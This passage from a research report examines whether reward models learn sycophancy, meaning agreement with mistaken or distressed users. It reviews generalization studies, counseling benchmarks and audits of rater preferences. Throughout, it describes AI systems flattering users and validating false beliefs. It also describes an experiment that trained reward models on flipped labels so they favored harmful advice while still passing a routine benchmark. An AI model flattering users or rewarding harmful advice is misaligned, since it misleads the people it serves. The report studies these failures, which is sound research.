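Clymer and colleagues also built test sets around specific mistakes, including flattery, common misconceptions and human-like errors of logic. In one set, the responder was offered $100 or some other reward for disobeying the instructions. Models that had generalized well from one school subject to another often failed on these sets. The table gives some of the results. Its fourth column shows how often the better answer was also the more predictable one for untrained LLaMA-30B, and the last shows the accuracy the model could reach when trained on the tested type itself.

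| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy | More predictable answer was better | Accuracy with training on the tested type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | Common misconceptions | 59% | 41% | 94% |
| Python | Requests for a wrong answer | 42% | 18% | 95% |
| US history | Requests for an unhelpful answer | 12% | 14% | 100% |
| Mathematics | Rewards for disobeying | 46% | 48% | 92% |
| Pattern puzzles | Trick questions in logic | 13% | 37% | 100% |
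| Pattern puzzles | Copying a user's mistake (sycophancy) | 94% | 52% | 97% |

The last column shows that the model could tell the good answers from the bad ones in every row, but training on another subject had not taught it to use that ability.

#### The pull of predictable text

Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, so a low-perplexity answer resembles what the model read in pre-training. Across the 69 shifts, the reward model did well where the better answer was also the more predictable one, and badly where it was not (the correlation was 0.7). It chose the more predictable answer on 70% of test examples, but chose the answer that followed the instructions on only 66%.

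The reason for this pattern is unclear. The design doesn't favor predictable text, since the layer that produces the score starts out random. The model may have learned predictability as a shortcut, because the preferred answers in the training data were often the more predictable ones. But the strength of that association only weakly predicted how often the model made the same mistakes as the rule (a correlation of 0.2). When Clymer and colleagues tried training sets in which the rule usually failed, the link between predictability and accuracy disappeared but did not reverse. It should have reversed if the model had simply learned to prefer whatever its training data rewarded. They lean toward the explanation that features common in pre-training text, such as a helpful or agreeable manner, are easier for the model to pick up, though they have only weak evidence for it.

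If the same thing happens in removed conversations, the reward gap depends partly on how people online reply to a post about a silent friend. Many tell the poster to cut the friend off, while others ask whether the friend is all right. The mix could easily vary with the topic and the forum.

#### Why larger models did not help

Clymer and colleagues compared models with 3 to 30 billion parameters. Larger models transferred better between subjects but did no better on average on the sets built around specific mistakes. More of their errors also matched those of the predictability rule.

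The accuracies in the last column of the table suggest why. Scale mostly adds ability, and the model already had enough ability for these sets. A larger model is better at recognizing both correct answers and typical ones. If the training data reward correctness and typicality together, greater size doesn't make the model particularly likely to learn to judge by correctness. This is compatible with the finding of Bai and colleagues that large models tolerate uneven mixtures, because their mixtures contained at least some comparisons that separated correctness from typicality.

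#### A puzzling success on sycophancy

The bottom row of the table is an exception, and it is the closest of the six to the subject of removed conversations. A reward model trained only on pattern puzzles scored 94% on a sycophancy set, almost as high as a model trained on that set's own subject matter. A model trained on a broad mix of ordinary instructions and exam questions scored about 42%, which is below chance, as calculated from the figures Clymer and colleagues report for that shift.

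The training data that looked more relevant therefore gave the worse result. Ordinary instructions may have taught the model to reward an agreeable manner, which puzzles could not teach. The wording of the test answers may also explain the result. Clymer and colleagues note that the preferred answers in their sycophancy examples often contain the same words, so a model can get nearly everything right or nearly everything wrong depending on whether it happens to favor or disfavor those words. Under either explanation, a single good score on a sycophancy test is poor evidence that a reward model will resist flattery in general.

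They also tried other ways of adapting the model to see whether the training method explained the poor results. On the 15 hardest shifts, ordinary fine-tuning closed about a twelfth of the gap between the predictability rule's accuracy and the best achievable accuracy. The most successful alternative, which finds a direction in the model's internal activations that separates good answers from bad, closed a quarter of the gap, but its accuracy was still near or below chance on six of the 15.

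### Leaving out part of a modern dataset

Reward models now start from far more capable language models and learn from far more than 650 examples, so the percentages from 2023 are no guide to current systems. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) ran a more recent test using *HelpSteer3-Preference*, an NVIDIA dataset of about 40,000 human comparisons in four parts: general conversation, science and mathematics, code, and languages other than English. They trained reward models with various parts left out and tested them on RM-Bench, a public benchmark for reward models. All the models started from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained as an assistant.

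| Training data | Chat | Math | Code | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four parts | 73.6% | 82.7% | 66.1% | 91.4% |
| Without general conversation | 74.0% | 74.1% | 66.2% | 94.5% |
| Without science and mathematics | 72.5% | 75.8% | 66.6% | 93.4% |
| Without code | 67.7% | 82.4% | 68.4% | 88.0% |
| Without other languages | 75.4% | 84.5% | 69.3% | 90.4% |

Leaving out science and mathematics lowered the math score by 7 points, as one would expect. Leaving out general conversation, almost half of the data, had no visible effect on chat but lowered the math score by more than 8 points. Leaving out code raised the code score and lowered the chat score by 6 points. Gaps of a point or two may be noise, but the larger ones show that removing one category can do damage in another that the developer was not thinking about. The chat score is also limited because RM-Bench makes its bad chat answers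 by inserting errors into good ones. It therefore measures whether a reward model detects errors, which has little to do with how the model scores replies to someone in distress.

The code result is the best evidence here for deletion. Wang and colleagues had told their raters to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness, while the benchmark counts only correctness. They say this mismatch likely explains why a model trained only on the code comparisons did poorly on code. It would also explain why removing those comparisons brought a small improvement of 2.3 points. A developer who deletes emotional conversations hopes for the same effect. With code, though, comparisons from science and mathematics also teach a model to value correct answers.

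Wang and colleagues had filtered out potentially unsafe prompts, yet every reward model trained on their data scored between 88% and 95% on safety. In the crowdworker experiment, by contrast, the helpfulness-only models of Bai and colleagues scored far below chance on harmful requests. The benchmarks differ, but the most likely explanation is that Wang and colleagues started from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to decline dangerous requests, and training on 40,000 comparisons about other things did not undo this.

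Filtering out conversations with upset users therefore never leaves a complete gap when a developer starts from an existing assistant. The reward model inherits whatever the assistant learned about those users in its own preference training, which may be good judgment or the sycophancy that the filter was meant to keep out.

#### Good scores on the retained data

Developers usually test a reward model on comparisons held back from its training set. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, examined how well results from such tests predict performance on other data. They trained reward models on one helpfulness dataset and tested them on two others, and did the same with three harmlessness datasets. The labels came from a smaller reward model, the "teacher", so the experiments partly measured how far a student model could outperform its teacher.

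A student's gain over its teacher on its training dataset was a poor predictor of its gain on other datasets. One student beat its teacher by 1.48 points on the dataset it had trained on and by 0.52 points on another harmlessness dataset. Another student slightly beat its teacher on its training dataset but scored 2.61 points lower than its teacher on a second helpfulness dataset. The datasets in each pair had the same broad purpose and differed only in their prompts, answers and rating procedures. Removed conversations are likely to differ from the retained ones by at least as much, and a developer who has deleted them all has none left to test the reward model on.

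The policy also does worse on kinds of text missing from its training data. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to summarize Reddit posts, then had it summarize news articles. An AI judge preferred its summaries to the human-written ones 36% of the time, compared with 83% when the model had instead learned from news summaries written by a larger model. Training on this synthetic data also made the models' answers more alike, which would be a drawback in conversations where people need different things.

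### What the base model brings

Christian and colleagues found the split in values between Llama and Gemma reward models in ten leading public models as well as in those they trained themselves. They tested the public models with 27 wordings of a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever. On average, the ten words that the Gemma models ranked highest included five about relationships and none about individual achievement or freedom. The Llama models' top ten included fewer than four about relationships and more than two about achievement or freedom. The Gemma models also ranked words about care and loyalty higher than the Llama models did, and words about fairness and authority lower.

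Nobody has shown that such preferences change how a reward model scores a long answer, but they plausibly could. Advice about the silent friend can stress repairing the friendship or protecting one's independence, and a reward model that leans toward one of these could score that advice higher regardless of the evidence of betrayal.

These leanings don't appear to fade in bigger models. Christian and colleagues compared the underlying language models, which had 1 to 70 billion parameters, in 21 pairings. The difference between Llama's "freedom" and Gemma's "love" appeared in every pairing and generally grew with model size.

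This complicates one proposed remedy for poor transfer. Le and colleagues penalize a reward model during training if its internal representations move too far from the original language model's, on the theory that the original ones are more broadly useful. In one case, this raised the student's lead over its teacher on an unfamiliar dataset from 0.60 to 4.41 points. But a reward model that stays close to its base may also keep more of the base's values. In a family of reward models trained with a similar constraint, Christian and colleagues found a striking difference between models built on Llama and those built on Gemma, even after more than 630,000 comparisons. They caution that showing the constraint was the cause would take a more targeted experiment.

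### Bias that spreads from retained conversations

Habits learned from the retained labels can also carry over into a removed conversation type. Puri and Prakash (2026) demonstrated an extreme case in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*. They took two strong public reward models already trained on 26 million comparisons and trained them further on 1,000 pairs of medical or financial advice, with the harmful answer marked as preferred in every pair. They then tested the models on eight kinds of advice, including relationship advice.

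Before the extra training, the Llama-based model never scored the harmful relationship advice higher. It did so in 55% of cases after training on the medical pairs and in 90% after training on the financial pairs. Relationships were the most resistant of the eight subjects. As a control, Puri and Prakash trained the same model to prefer the politer of two sound medical answers, and it then favored harmful relationship advice in only 2% of cases. The content of the labels evidently mattered far more than narrow training itself.

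The bias spread to other requests for personal advice but mostly no further. In a separate test with open-ended questions, the two altered models favored the harmful answer in 69% and 90% of pairs about the user's husband, but in 0% and 3% of pairs about historical figures. The models lost only about five points on a standard benchmark, so they could easily have passed a routine check.

Ordinary datasets don't have all their labels reversed, and raters who like validation are a much milder problem than raters who like dangerous advice. The 26 million earlier comparisons may also have included many about relationships, so the experiment concerns how a bias spreads rather than the effect of missing data. Still, it weakens the case for a narrow filter. Suppose the raters who endorsed the betrayal theory also tended to endorse users' theories about their symptoms or investments. A developer who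 deleted only the relationship conversations would leave that tendency in the rest of the data, and the reward model could learn it there and apply it to relationships. Good habits might spread the same way, though Puri and Prakash did not test that.

### Political statements after the political examples are gone

The study closest to a direct test is *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, in which Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) trained reward models to prefer true statements to false ones. They used four datasets of facts, after removing the explicitly political content they found. They then used the models to score 13,855 pairs of political statements, each pairing a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic.

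Left-leaning statements scored higher on average in 11 of the 12 combinations of three model sizes and four datasets. The larger models usually leaned further left. Fulay and colleagues checked whether the cause might be style, for example if false statements and right-leaning statements both used more negations. A simple model that uses only short runs of words showed a similar lean on just one of the four datasets, so style does not explain most of the result. The lean also varied by topic, with the reward models favoring the left-leaning side on labor unions and the right-leaning side on taxes and the death penalty. Fulay and colleagues suspect that some of this comes from associations learned in pre-training.

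The reward models were thus biased on a subject that their training data barely covered. A developer who removes belief-laden conversations in the hope of neutral scores can expect similar bias. If the bias changes direction between topics, it would be hard to cancel with a single correction.

The experiment is not a direct test. Political content made up about 2% of one dataset and less than 1% of the others, so there was little to remove. Fulay and colleagues also did not compare their models with versions trained on the original data. The statements were presented on their own, without a user whose beliefs an answer could flatter.

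A proper test would need a second reward model trained on the same number of comparisons, with a random selection deleted instead of the emotional ones, just as Bai and colleagues held their total at 42,000. It would need at least two base models, because the base contributes so much. The test conversations would have to include both users who are right and users who are wrong, since a reward model that always favors correction would otherwise look perfect. The filter would have to remove almost every emotional conversation, because in some of the shifts that Clymer and colleagues studied, six examples of the missing type among 650 were enough to transform the result.

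## Tests of public reward models on counseling and false-belief conversations

The experiments described so far controlled the training data but mostly tested subjects other than those of the removed conversations. Researchers have also tested finished public reward models on counseling sessions, mistaken beliefs and moral questions, which are much closer to the removed conversations. These tests did not control the training data, because each model's developer had already chosen it.

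### Counseling sessions

In cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT), a counselor helps a client notice and examine distressing thoughts, such as the conclusion that a friend who has gone silent isn't a real friend. *PRMB* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark built from 118 CBT cases of six sessions each. The cases come from textbooks, the American Psychological Association's website and a dataset of simulated counseling. Each of the 13,893 test items gives the reward model a summary of the earlier sessions, a summary of the current one and the latest exchange. In half of the items the model compares two replies, and in the other half it has to rank one reply above four others.

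The preferred reply is always what the counselor said in the original case. For the rejected replies, Zhou and colleagues used a review that sorts therapy clients' complaints into 21 kinds of bad experience, such as not being listened to or losing hope. They had ten language models write replies that would give the client one of these experiences, with flaws subtle enough that only an expert would notice. They then discarded replies that were incomplete, off-topic, openly unsafe or very different in length from the counselor's.

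Three licensed CBT practitioners checked 200 of the pairs. Individually, they chose the counselor's reply in 86%, 92% and 94% of pairs. The majority chose it in 96%, and all three agreed in 84%. These figures imply that all three preferred the supposedly harmful reply in about 4% of pairs. A few labels are therefore probably wrong, and a perfect judge would score about 96%.

Zhou and colleagues tested 16 models, some of them reward models and others general language models prompted to act as judges. The table shows a selection.

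| Model | Accuracy on pairs | Ranked the right reply above four others |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 86% | 67% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp (judge) | 78% | 73% |
| GPT-4o-mini (judge) | 84% | 63% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 84% | 61% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 73% | 46% |
| InternLM2-1.8B-Reward | 70% | 40% |
| Random guessing | 50% | 20% |

On pairs, the top reward model did about as well as the practitioner who agreed least with the labels. Its accuracy dropped to 67% when it had to score a good answer above four others, mostly because this requires four correct comparisons instead of one. If its errors were independent, a model that is right on 86% of pairs would get all four comparisons right only 56% of the time. The 67% figure is still more relevant to best-of-N selection, where a single overrated answer can displace a good one. Zhou and colleagues don't report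 how well practitioners do on this harder task.

The models had the most trouble detecting slow, cumulative harms. Averaged over six of the better models, accuracy on pairs was 85.8% when the flaw was misbehavior by the therapist, such as judging the client, and 79.4% when it was a bad effect of the treatment. In the ranking task, the averages for the broad groups of harms were much closer, at 65 to 68%, but the models often fell below 65% on replies meant to leave the client with worse problems, less hope or unpleasant feelings. This is worrying for the friend conversation, where endorsing the betrayal theory feels kind at the time but may lead the user to lose a friend later. Part of the difference could come from the test itself, because a single reply can be plainly judgmental but can only hint at a harm that builds up over months.

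Most models ranked replies less accurately in the middle and later sessions, but the top model's average accuracy rose from 75.8% in the early sessions to 81.2% in the late ones.

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether reward models that score well on their benchmark pick better replies. Four policies each wrote 16 replies per prompt, and each reward model picked one. Reward models that ranked higher on the benchmark tended to pick replies closer to the real counselor's (a rank correlation of 0.70, against 0.63 for a general benchmark). But the researchers measured closeness with BERTScore, which compares the wording of two texts and doesn't measure whether a reply is good therapy. The reported significance levels also correspond to only nine reward models, too few to show that the counseling benchmark predicts better than the general one.

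The larger limitation here is that none of the 21 bad experiences involves too much agreement. The clients complained of coldness, judgment, confusion and lack of progress. A reward model that simply scored warm, supportive replies higher could do very well on this benchmark and still reward agreement with the betrayal theory.

### Users who are wrong

Shapira and colleagues measured the reward gap on factual questions where the user suggests a mistaken answer or challenges what the assistant has said. In one prompt, the user asks whether muscle turns into fat without exercise, and adds that they think it does but aren't sure. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers with instructions to support the user and 64 with instructions to put accuracy first. Three public reward models then scored all 128 answers.

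Agreeing answers scored higher on average than correcting answers for roughly 30 to 40% of prompts and lower for most of the rest, so these reward models had no general preference for agreement. The share of prompts where agreeing answers scored higher was slightly larger when the user pushed back with "Are you sure?" It was about the same for all three reward models, even though they ranged from 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters.

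They then split the prompts by the sign of the gap and applied best-of-N to answers from a different policy. As N grew, the selected answers agreed with the user more often on prompts with a positive gap and less often on prompts with a negative gap, as the amplification theorems predict. A developer can therefore use a gap measured on one model's answers to predict how selection will affect another model's answers.

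The 30 to 40% figure is rough. The two sets of instructions probably changed the tone of the answers as well as their content, and Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that a reward model may have been responding to an encouraging style. They did not control for length or sentiment. Not every prompt contained a false belief. In one, the user asks for the assistant's favorite color and suggests blue. All three reward models are also small and old by current standards.

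In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested newer reward models on multiple-choice questions about general knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They kept only the questions on which a reward model scored the correct answer highest when the user made no suggestion. They then added a right or wrong suggestion to the user's message and recorded how often the model favored the suggested answer.

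| Reward model | Favored a wrong suggestion | Favored a right suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 24% | 96% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 58% | over 99% |
| DeBERTa (an older model) | 63% | 60% |

Ideally the middle column would be 0% and the last one 100%. Every model had already scored the right answer to these questions highest, so the errors in the middle column came from the user's suggestion alone.

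Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 appears from its name to be the model that came first on the counseling benchmark. In this test, it favored the user's wrong answer more than half the time. A developer who used counseling scores to pick a reward model for emotional conversations would have chosen one of the most sycophantic of the five models.

Fein and colleagues tried to remove this bias by finding a direction in the model's internal representations that corresponds to agreeing with the user and subtracting it. The same technique worked for simpler biases, such as a preference for long answers. For agreement, it could not reduce the harmful kind without also reducing the helpful kind or causing other trade-offs. They conclude that the model represents agreement together with signals it needs for judging quality. There may therefore be no easy way to fix a sycophantic reward model after training,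 in which case the developer would have to change the training data.

Their finding about hedging probably matters more for the friend conversation than the one about suggested answers. All five models scored a confident wrong answer above the same wrong answer introduced with "I'm not entirely sure". When the correct answer included this phrase, accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. The answer that questions the user has to be tentative, because the assistant doesn't know why the friend went quiet, while the validating answer can be firm. A reward model that penalizes hedging could therefore score the validating answer higher even if it doesn't reward agreement itself.

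Human raters share some of these preferences. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), a study of biases in preference models, compared four reward models with human judgments and found that the models favored agreeable answers about as often as people did. General language models acting as judges favored them more than people did. The four reward models' preference for agreement therefore looks more like something they learned accurately from labels than an accident of extrapolation.

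### Moral questions, faith and differing preferences

Reward models score higher on tests of moral questions, though the scores depend on the test. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, closely examined five leading reward models. In one test, the models read about a person's situation and intention and scored two courses of action, one of which broke a social norm that the prompt did not state. They favored the acceptable action in 88 to 95% of cases. They scored only 70 to 75% on a second test, which was based on several schools of ethics.

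Much of that shortfall came from the wording of the prompt. On everyday moral judgments, the largest of the five models scored 39%, worse than guessing. It scored 99.6% on the same pairs when the prompt made clear what kind of answer to favor. Someone who saw only the first score could wrongly conclude that the model lacked moral sense.

The evidence on religion is more limited. Ghazaryan and Dönmez found that all five models leaned away from religious stereotypes, but they had only 78 pairs, and the lean was statistically significant in just one model. All five leaned toward gender stereotypes. In four of the models, opposite leanings on different subjects nearly canceled out, so their overall scores showed little bias. A developer who averages the reward gap over grief, health and politics could miss opposite leanings in the same way.

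*EVALUESTEER* (2025), which includes questions such as "Should I believe in God?", tests whether a reward model can favor the answer that fits a given user's values. That standard is reasonable for a question of faith, but it would reward sycophancy in the panic-attack conversation.

A good reward model has to change its ranking of answers with the user's situation. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested a simple form of this. Each of its 1,097 items has four answers in different styles and, for each answer, a prompt that makes it the best choice. For example, a request for a precise legal definition of armed robbery calls for the terse, formal answer, while a request to explain it to teenagers at a safety workshop calls for the chatty one. The best of 24 model configurations ranked the right answer first 49% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

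The rankings also often changed when Zhou and Li reworded a prompt without changing its meaning. The most accurate dedicated reward model kept the same order of answers across all three wordings in only 58% of cases. A reward gap measured on one phrasing of a worry may therefore not hold when another user phrases it differently. The benchmark covers only style, such as formality and length, and language models wrote all of its answers. Still, if reward models often miss a preference stated in the prompt, they will probably do no better when the relevant difference is whether the user has grounds for a belief.

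### What a low score can mean

None of these tests shows why a reward model did badly. It may have had no such conversations in its training data, it may have had them with labels that reward the wrong answers, or the questions may simply be hard. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher could add a third reward model, trained on expert labels, to the comparison of models trained with and without the conversations, and check all three against experts' judgments. The explanations predict different results:

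| Emotional conversations in the training data | If missing data is the problem | If bad labels are the problem | If the questions are hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted | Low score | Better than with the original labels | Low score |
| Kept with the original labels | High score | Low score | Low score |
| Kept with expert labels | High score | High score | Low score |

Zhang, Eack and Chen (2025), in *Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs' Psycho-Counseling Skills*, came closest to this comparison. They collected about 26,000 messages from counseling clients and had 20 language models reply as therapists. GPT-4o scored the replies on seven principles developed with experts in social work and psychiatry, including empathy and whether the reply encourages clients to examine their own thoughts. Reward models trained only on HelpSteer2, a general dataset, picked the better counseling reply about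 82% of the time. Adding about 34,000 counseling pairs to the training data raised this to more than 97% with the same underlying language models, and slightly raised their scores on a general benchmark.

The questions were evidently not too hard, and training on general data alone had left a gap of about 16 points. But GPT-4o labeled both the training and test pairs, so some of the gain must come from learning GPT-4o's preferences. In a sample of 200 pairs, two professional therapists agreed with its labels 92% and 85% of the time, less often than the trained reward models did. Zhang and colleagues also didn't test a version trained on the same conversations with ordinary raters' labels, so their results can't show whether bad labels do more harm than deleting the conversations.

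Tests of public reward models suggest that a subject's absence from the training data only partly explains poor scores on it. An 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model scored 58% on the counseling pairs, far below the 82% of a similar-sized model trained on HelpSteer2 alone. Yet Skywork's training data includes HelpSteer2 and several other datasets. The two models may differ in other ways, but a lack of counseling data can hardly explain why the one with more general data did so much worse. The additional comparisons may have taught it preferences that are wrong for counseling.

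The underlying language model also matters. The two 8-billion-parameter Skywork models in the PRMB table went through the same training process but started from different models, Qwen and Llama, and their scores on pairs differ by more than 10 points. The Llama version led a major general leaderboard when Fein and colleagues tested it, but ranked fourteenth of 16 on counseling. This fits Christian and colleagues' findings on the influence of the starting model.

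## Audits of preference data: what the conversations would teach if kept

If a developer keeps emotional and belief-laden conversations, the reward model learns whatever preferences their labels contain. Researchers have measured those preferences in several published datasets and found that, on average, raters slightly favor answers that agree with the user. This preference depends heavily on who judged the answers and what the user had claimed.

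### The regression behind the claim

Much of the early evidence that raters reward agreement comes from Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They took 15,000 random pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, the published version of the crowdworker data that Bai and colleagues collected. GPT-4 compared the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic, more assertive or closer to the beliefs the user had stated or implied. A regression then predicted the rater's choice:

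$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\left(\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i\right)$$

Here $\phi_i$ is +1 if answer A has more of feature $i$, −1 if answer B does, and 0 if they are equal. The weight $\alpha_i$ measures how much the feature affects the choice when the other features stay the same.

The regression predicted 71.3% of choices in held-out pairs, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. No single feature changed a response's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest features, though assertiveness had a stronger effect in some versions of the analysis. Raters also favored truthful answers.

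The regression also controlled for empathy and truthfulness, so the effect of matching beliefs should not just reflect a preference for warm answers or users often being right. But the truthfulness control is only as reliable as GPT-4's judgment of what was true. The regression also gives one average for the whole dataset, so it cannot show whether raters reward agreement even when a user is wrong about a friend, or only in cases such as a user being right about a recipe.

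### Preferring warmth and preferring endorsement

Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) studied personal advice in *Social Sycophancy*. They define social sycophancy as protecting a user's desired self-image too much, and had GPT-4o check answers for several signs of it, including emotional validation, indirect language such as hedging, and accepting the user's framing. In one example, similar to the case of the silent friend, a user asks how to stop overthinking when people don't text back. A human reply suggests remembering the times the user couldn't answer right away, while GPT-4o says the anxiety is completely understandable.

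Across 1,404 requests for advice from three preference datasets, the preferred answers contained more emotional validation and more indirect language than the rejected ones, but were no more likely to accept the user's framing. Bhattacharjee and colleagues note that a later version of the study covered four datasets and found slightly higher rates of social sycophancy in the preferred answers.

Some of that difference may not be sycophancy. *FIGS* (2026), a benchmark designed to measure sycophancy without penalizing empathy, points out that the emotional-validation measure flags any acknowledgment of feelings, even at the start of a correct and independent answer. Both answers in the friend conversation acknowledge the hurt, so the measure would flag both. Only the framing measure would distinguish the answer that endorses the betrayal theory from the one that questions it, and Cheng and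 colleagues found no preference on that measure.

They may have found none because few pairs gave raters a choice between an answer that accepts the user's framing and one that challenges it. In a separate test of eight assistants, the models accepted the framing in 90% of their answers, compared with 60% for people. At the models' rate, only 18% of pairs drawn at random would contain one of each. Even careful raters cannot teach a reward model much about challenging a user if both answers in most pairs accept the framing.

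### Separating warranted from unwarranted agreement

In October 2026, Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta published the most detailed audit. Their grader, a language model with detailed instructions, first finds the claims in the user's message and judges how well supported each one is. It then rates the assistant's response to each claim on a seven-point scale from strong challenge (0) to explicit validation (6). The two judgments together determine whether the agreement was appropriate. Validating a refuted claim counts as inappropriate agreement, but explicitly validating a true one does not.

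One of the team's own examples is an emotional conversation. A landlord has ignored black mold for six months, and the user's daughter has developed breathing problems. The user wants to post reviews from several accounts to ruin the landlord's ratings. In a good answer, the assistant sympathizes and accepts that warning other tenants is legitimate, but objects to the fake reviews and suggests one honest, documented review instead. The grader should not penalize the assistant for sympathizing.

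Bhattacharjee and colleagues applied the grader to three datasets:

- In HH-RLHF, paid crowdworkers chose the more helpful answer from the position of the user.
- In Chatbot Arena, members of the public compared answers, usually from two different models, on an open website.
- In Community Alignment, annotators in five countries chose among four answers, in a project designed to capture differences in values.

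The margin is the percentage of pairs in which the preferred answer was higher on the seven-step scale than the other answer, minus the percentage in which it was lower. In HH-RLHF, the preferred answer was more agreeable in 35.5% of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9%, a margin of 10.6 points. The margin was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment.

Ties account for the difference between the first two datasets. When one answer was more agreeable, raters chose it 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% of the time in Community Alignment.

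The grader matched the majority of three human judges on 92% of 299 examples, and in every disagreement it flagged an answer that the majority considered acceptable. Using two other language models as graders also produced positive margins in all three datasets, though any two graders agreed on which answer was more agreeable, or on a tie, in only 54 to 61% of answer pairs. Random grading errors would push the margins toward zero, so the raters' real preferences may be somewhat stronger than measured.

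### Where raters reward agreement

The averages hide large differences between types of claim. The table gives the margin in percentage points. "Invalid" means that evidence refutes the claim, and "unverifiable" means that it is about a personal experience or situation that nobody else can check.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
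| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
| Unverifiable, about the user's own actions or work | +8.6 | +7.9 | −1.5 |
| Unverifiable, from a user who is closed to disagreement | +5.6 | +17.2 | −1.4 |

Many of the positive margins are for valid claims, where raters were right to prefer agreement. Invalid moral and interpersonal claims matter most for a developer thinking of deleting sensitive conversations. Chatbot Arena voters favored agreement with these claims more strongly than with valid ones, while Community Alignment annotators slightly favored the less agreeable answers. The friend conversation probably belongs in the last row, because the user treats the matter as settled. The two datasets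 differ in a similar way in that row.

The possible effect can be roughly estimated by assuming that ties are as common among invalid moral claims as in each dataset overall, and that the more agreeable answer in each untied pair is the one that agrees with the user. Under these assumptions, raters chose the agreeing answer 74% of the time in Chatbot Arena, 53% in HH-RLHF and 46% in Community Alignment. In the earlier invented example, the policy agreed with mistaken users 30% of the time before training. Training it with a reward model that learned these preferences would change that rate to 55%, 32% and 27% respectively. Removing the conversations gave rates from 16% to 49%, depending on how the reward model extrapolated. Keeping them with labels like those in Chatbot Arena would therefore produce more agreement with mistaken users than any of the removal cases, while labels like those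 in Community Alignment would reduce agreement slightly from its level before training.

Both figures for invalid moral claims may be imprecise. Bhattacharjee and colleagues report only types of claim with more than 100 comparisons, and a margin based on little more than 100 could easily be off by 13 or 14 points. With an error that large, the Chatbot Arena figure would still be clearly positive, but the other figure, −2.3, could not be distinguished from zero.

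#### Raters, instructions and conversations

Bhattacharjee and colleagues attribute part of the contrast to how each project collected its labels. Chatbot Arena voters pick whichever answer they personally like, while Community Alignment annotators may be thinking more explicitly about values. This explanation is plausible, and the same team found that changing only an AI judge's instructions affected how often the policy trained with that judge agreed inappropriately. But the three datasets also contain different conversations and answers from different models, and no one had both groups label the same pairs.

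The margin in Community Alignment was also small (+0.7) in English conversations alone, so language does not explain it. Nationality doesn't fully explain it either. Annotators in the United States preferred less agreeable answers to contested claims that users made about themselves, by 14.2 points, but favored agreement with invalid factual claims by 10.1 points. The Community Alignment procedure evidently does not protect against every kind of sycophancy.

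The stakes of the conversation also had no consistent effect. In Chatbot Arena, the margin rose from 7.8 points in low-stakes conversations to 16.3 in high-stakes ones, while in HH-RLHF it fell from 12.5 to 2.9. Developers cannot assume that raters become more careful when a mistake could hurt the user. To know what their labels on emotional conversations teach, they have to audit their own data.

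### What a topic filter deletes

A filter that removes conversations by topic deletes good labels along with bad ones. Bhattacharjee and colleagues counted both inappropriate pushback and inappropriate agreement. The table shows how often the two answers in a pair differed in one of these ways and which answer the rater chose. Each percentage is a share of all pairs, across all topics.

| Rater's choice | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
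|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the answer that agreed inappropriately | 8.8% | 10.9% | 6.6% |
| Rejected the answer that agreed inappropriately | 6.4% | 8.8% | 6.5% |
| Chose the answer that pushed back inappropriately | 5.9% | 2.2% | 1.1% |
| Rejected the answer that pushed back inappropriately | 8.5% | 6.3% | 1.7% |

When Chatbot Arena raters chose between an answer with inappropriate pushback and one without it, they rejected the pushback 74% of the time. They preferred answers with inappropriate agreement to answers without it only 55% of the time. In all three datasets, labels that penalize one of these two mistakes slightly outnumber labels that reward one, if we add up the rows and ignore any pairs that appear twice. The balance is probably worse in Chatbot Arena's conversations about invalid moral claims, but even there a topic filter would also remove every comparison in which a voter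 rejected an answer for flattering the user or doubting someone who was right.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest auditing preference data by the validity of the claim, the user's openness to disagreement and the subject, and then reweighting the data. A developer could give less weight to pairs that reward agreement with invalid claims and leave other emotional conversations unchanged. This takes more work than a topic filter because a person or model has to assess every claim.

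A topic filter also leaves in many labels that favor agreement. In HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, when a user made a valid factual claim, raters preferred more agreeable answers by more than 14 points. Those labels are sound, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn that a model trained on them could learn to reward agreement in general. If the developer has deleted the emotional conversations, the model could then score replies in such conversations by how much they agree with the user.

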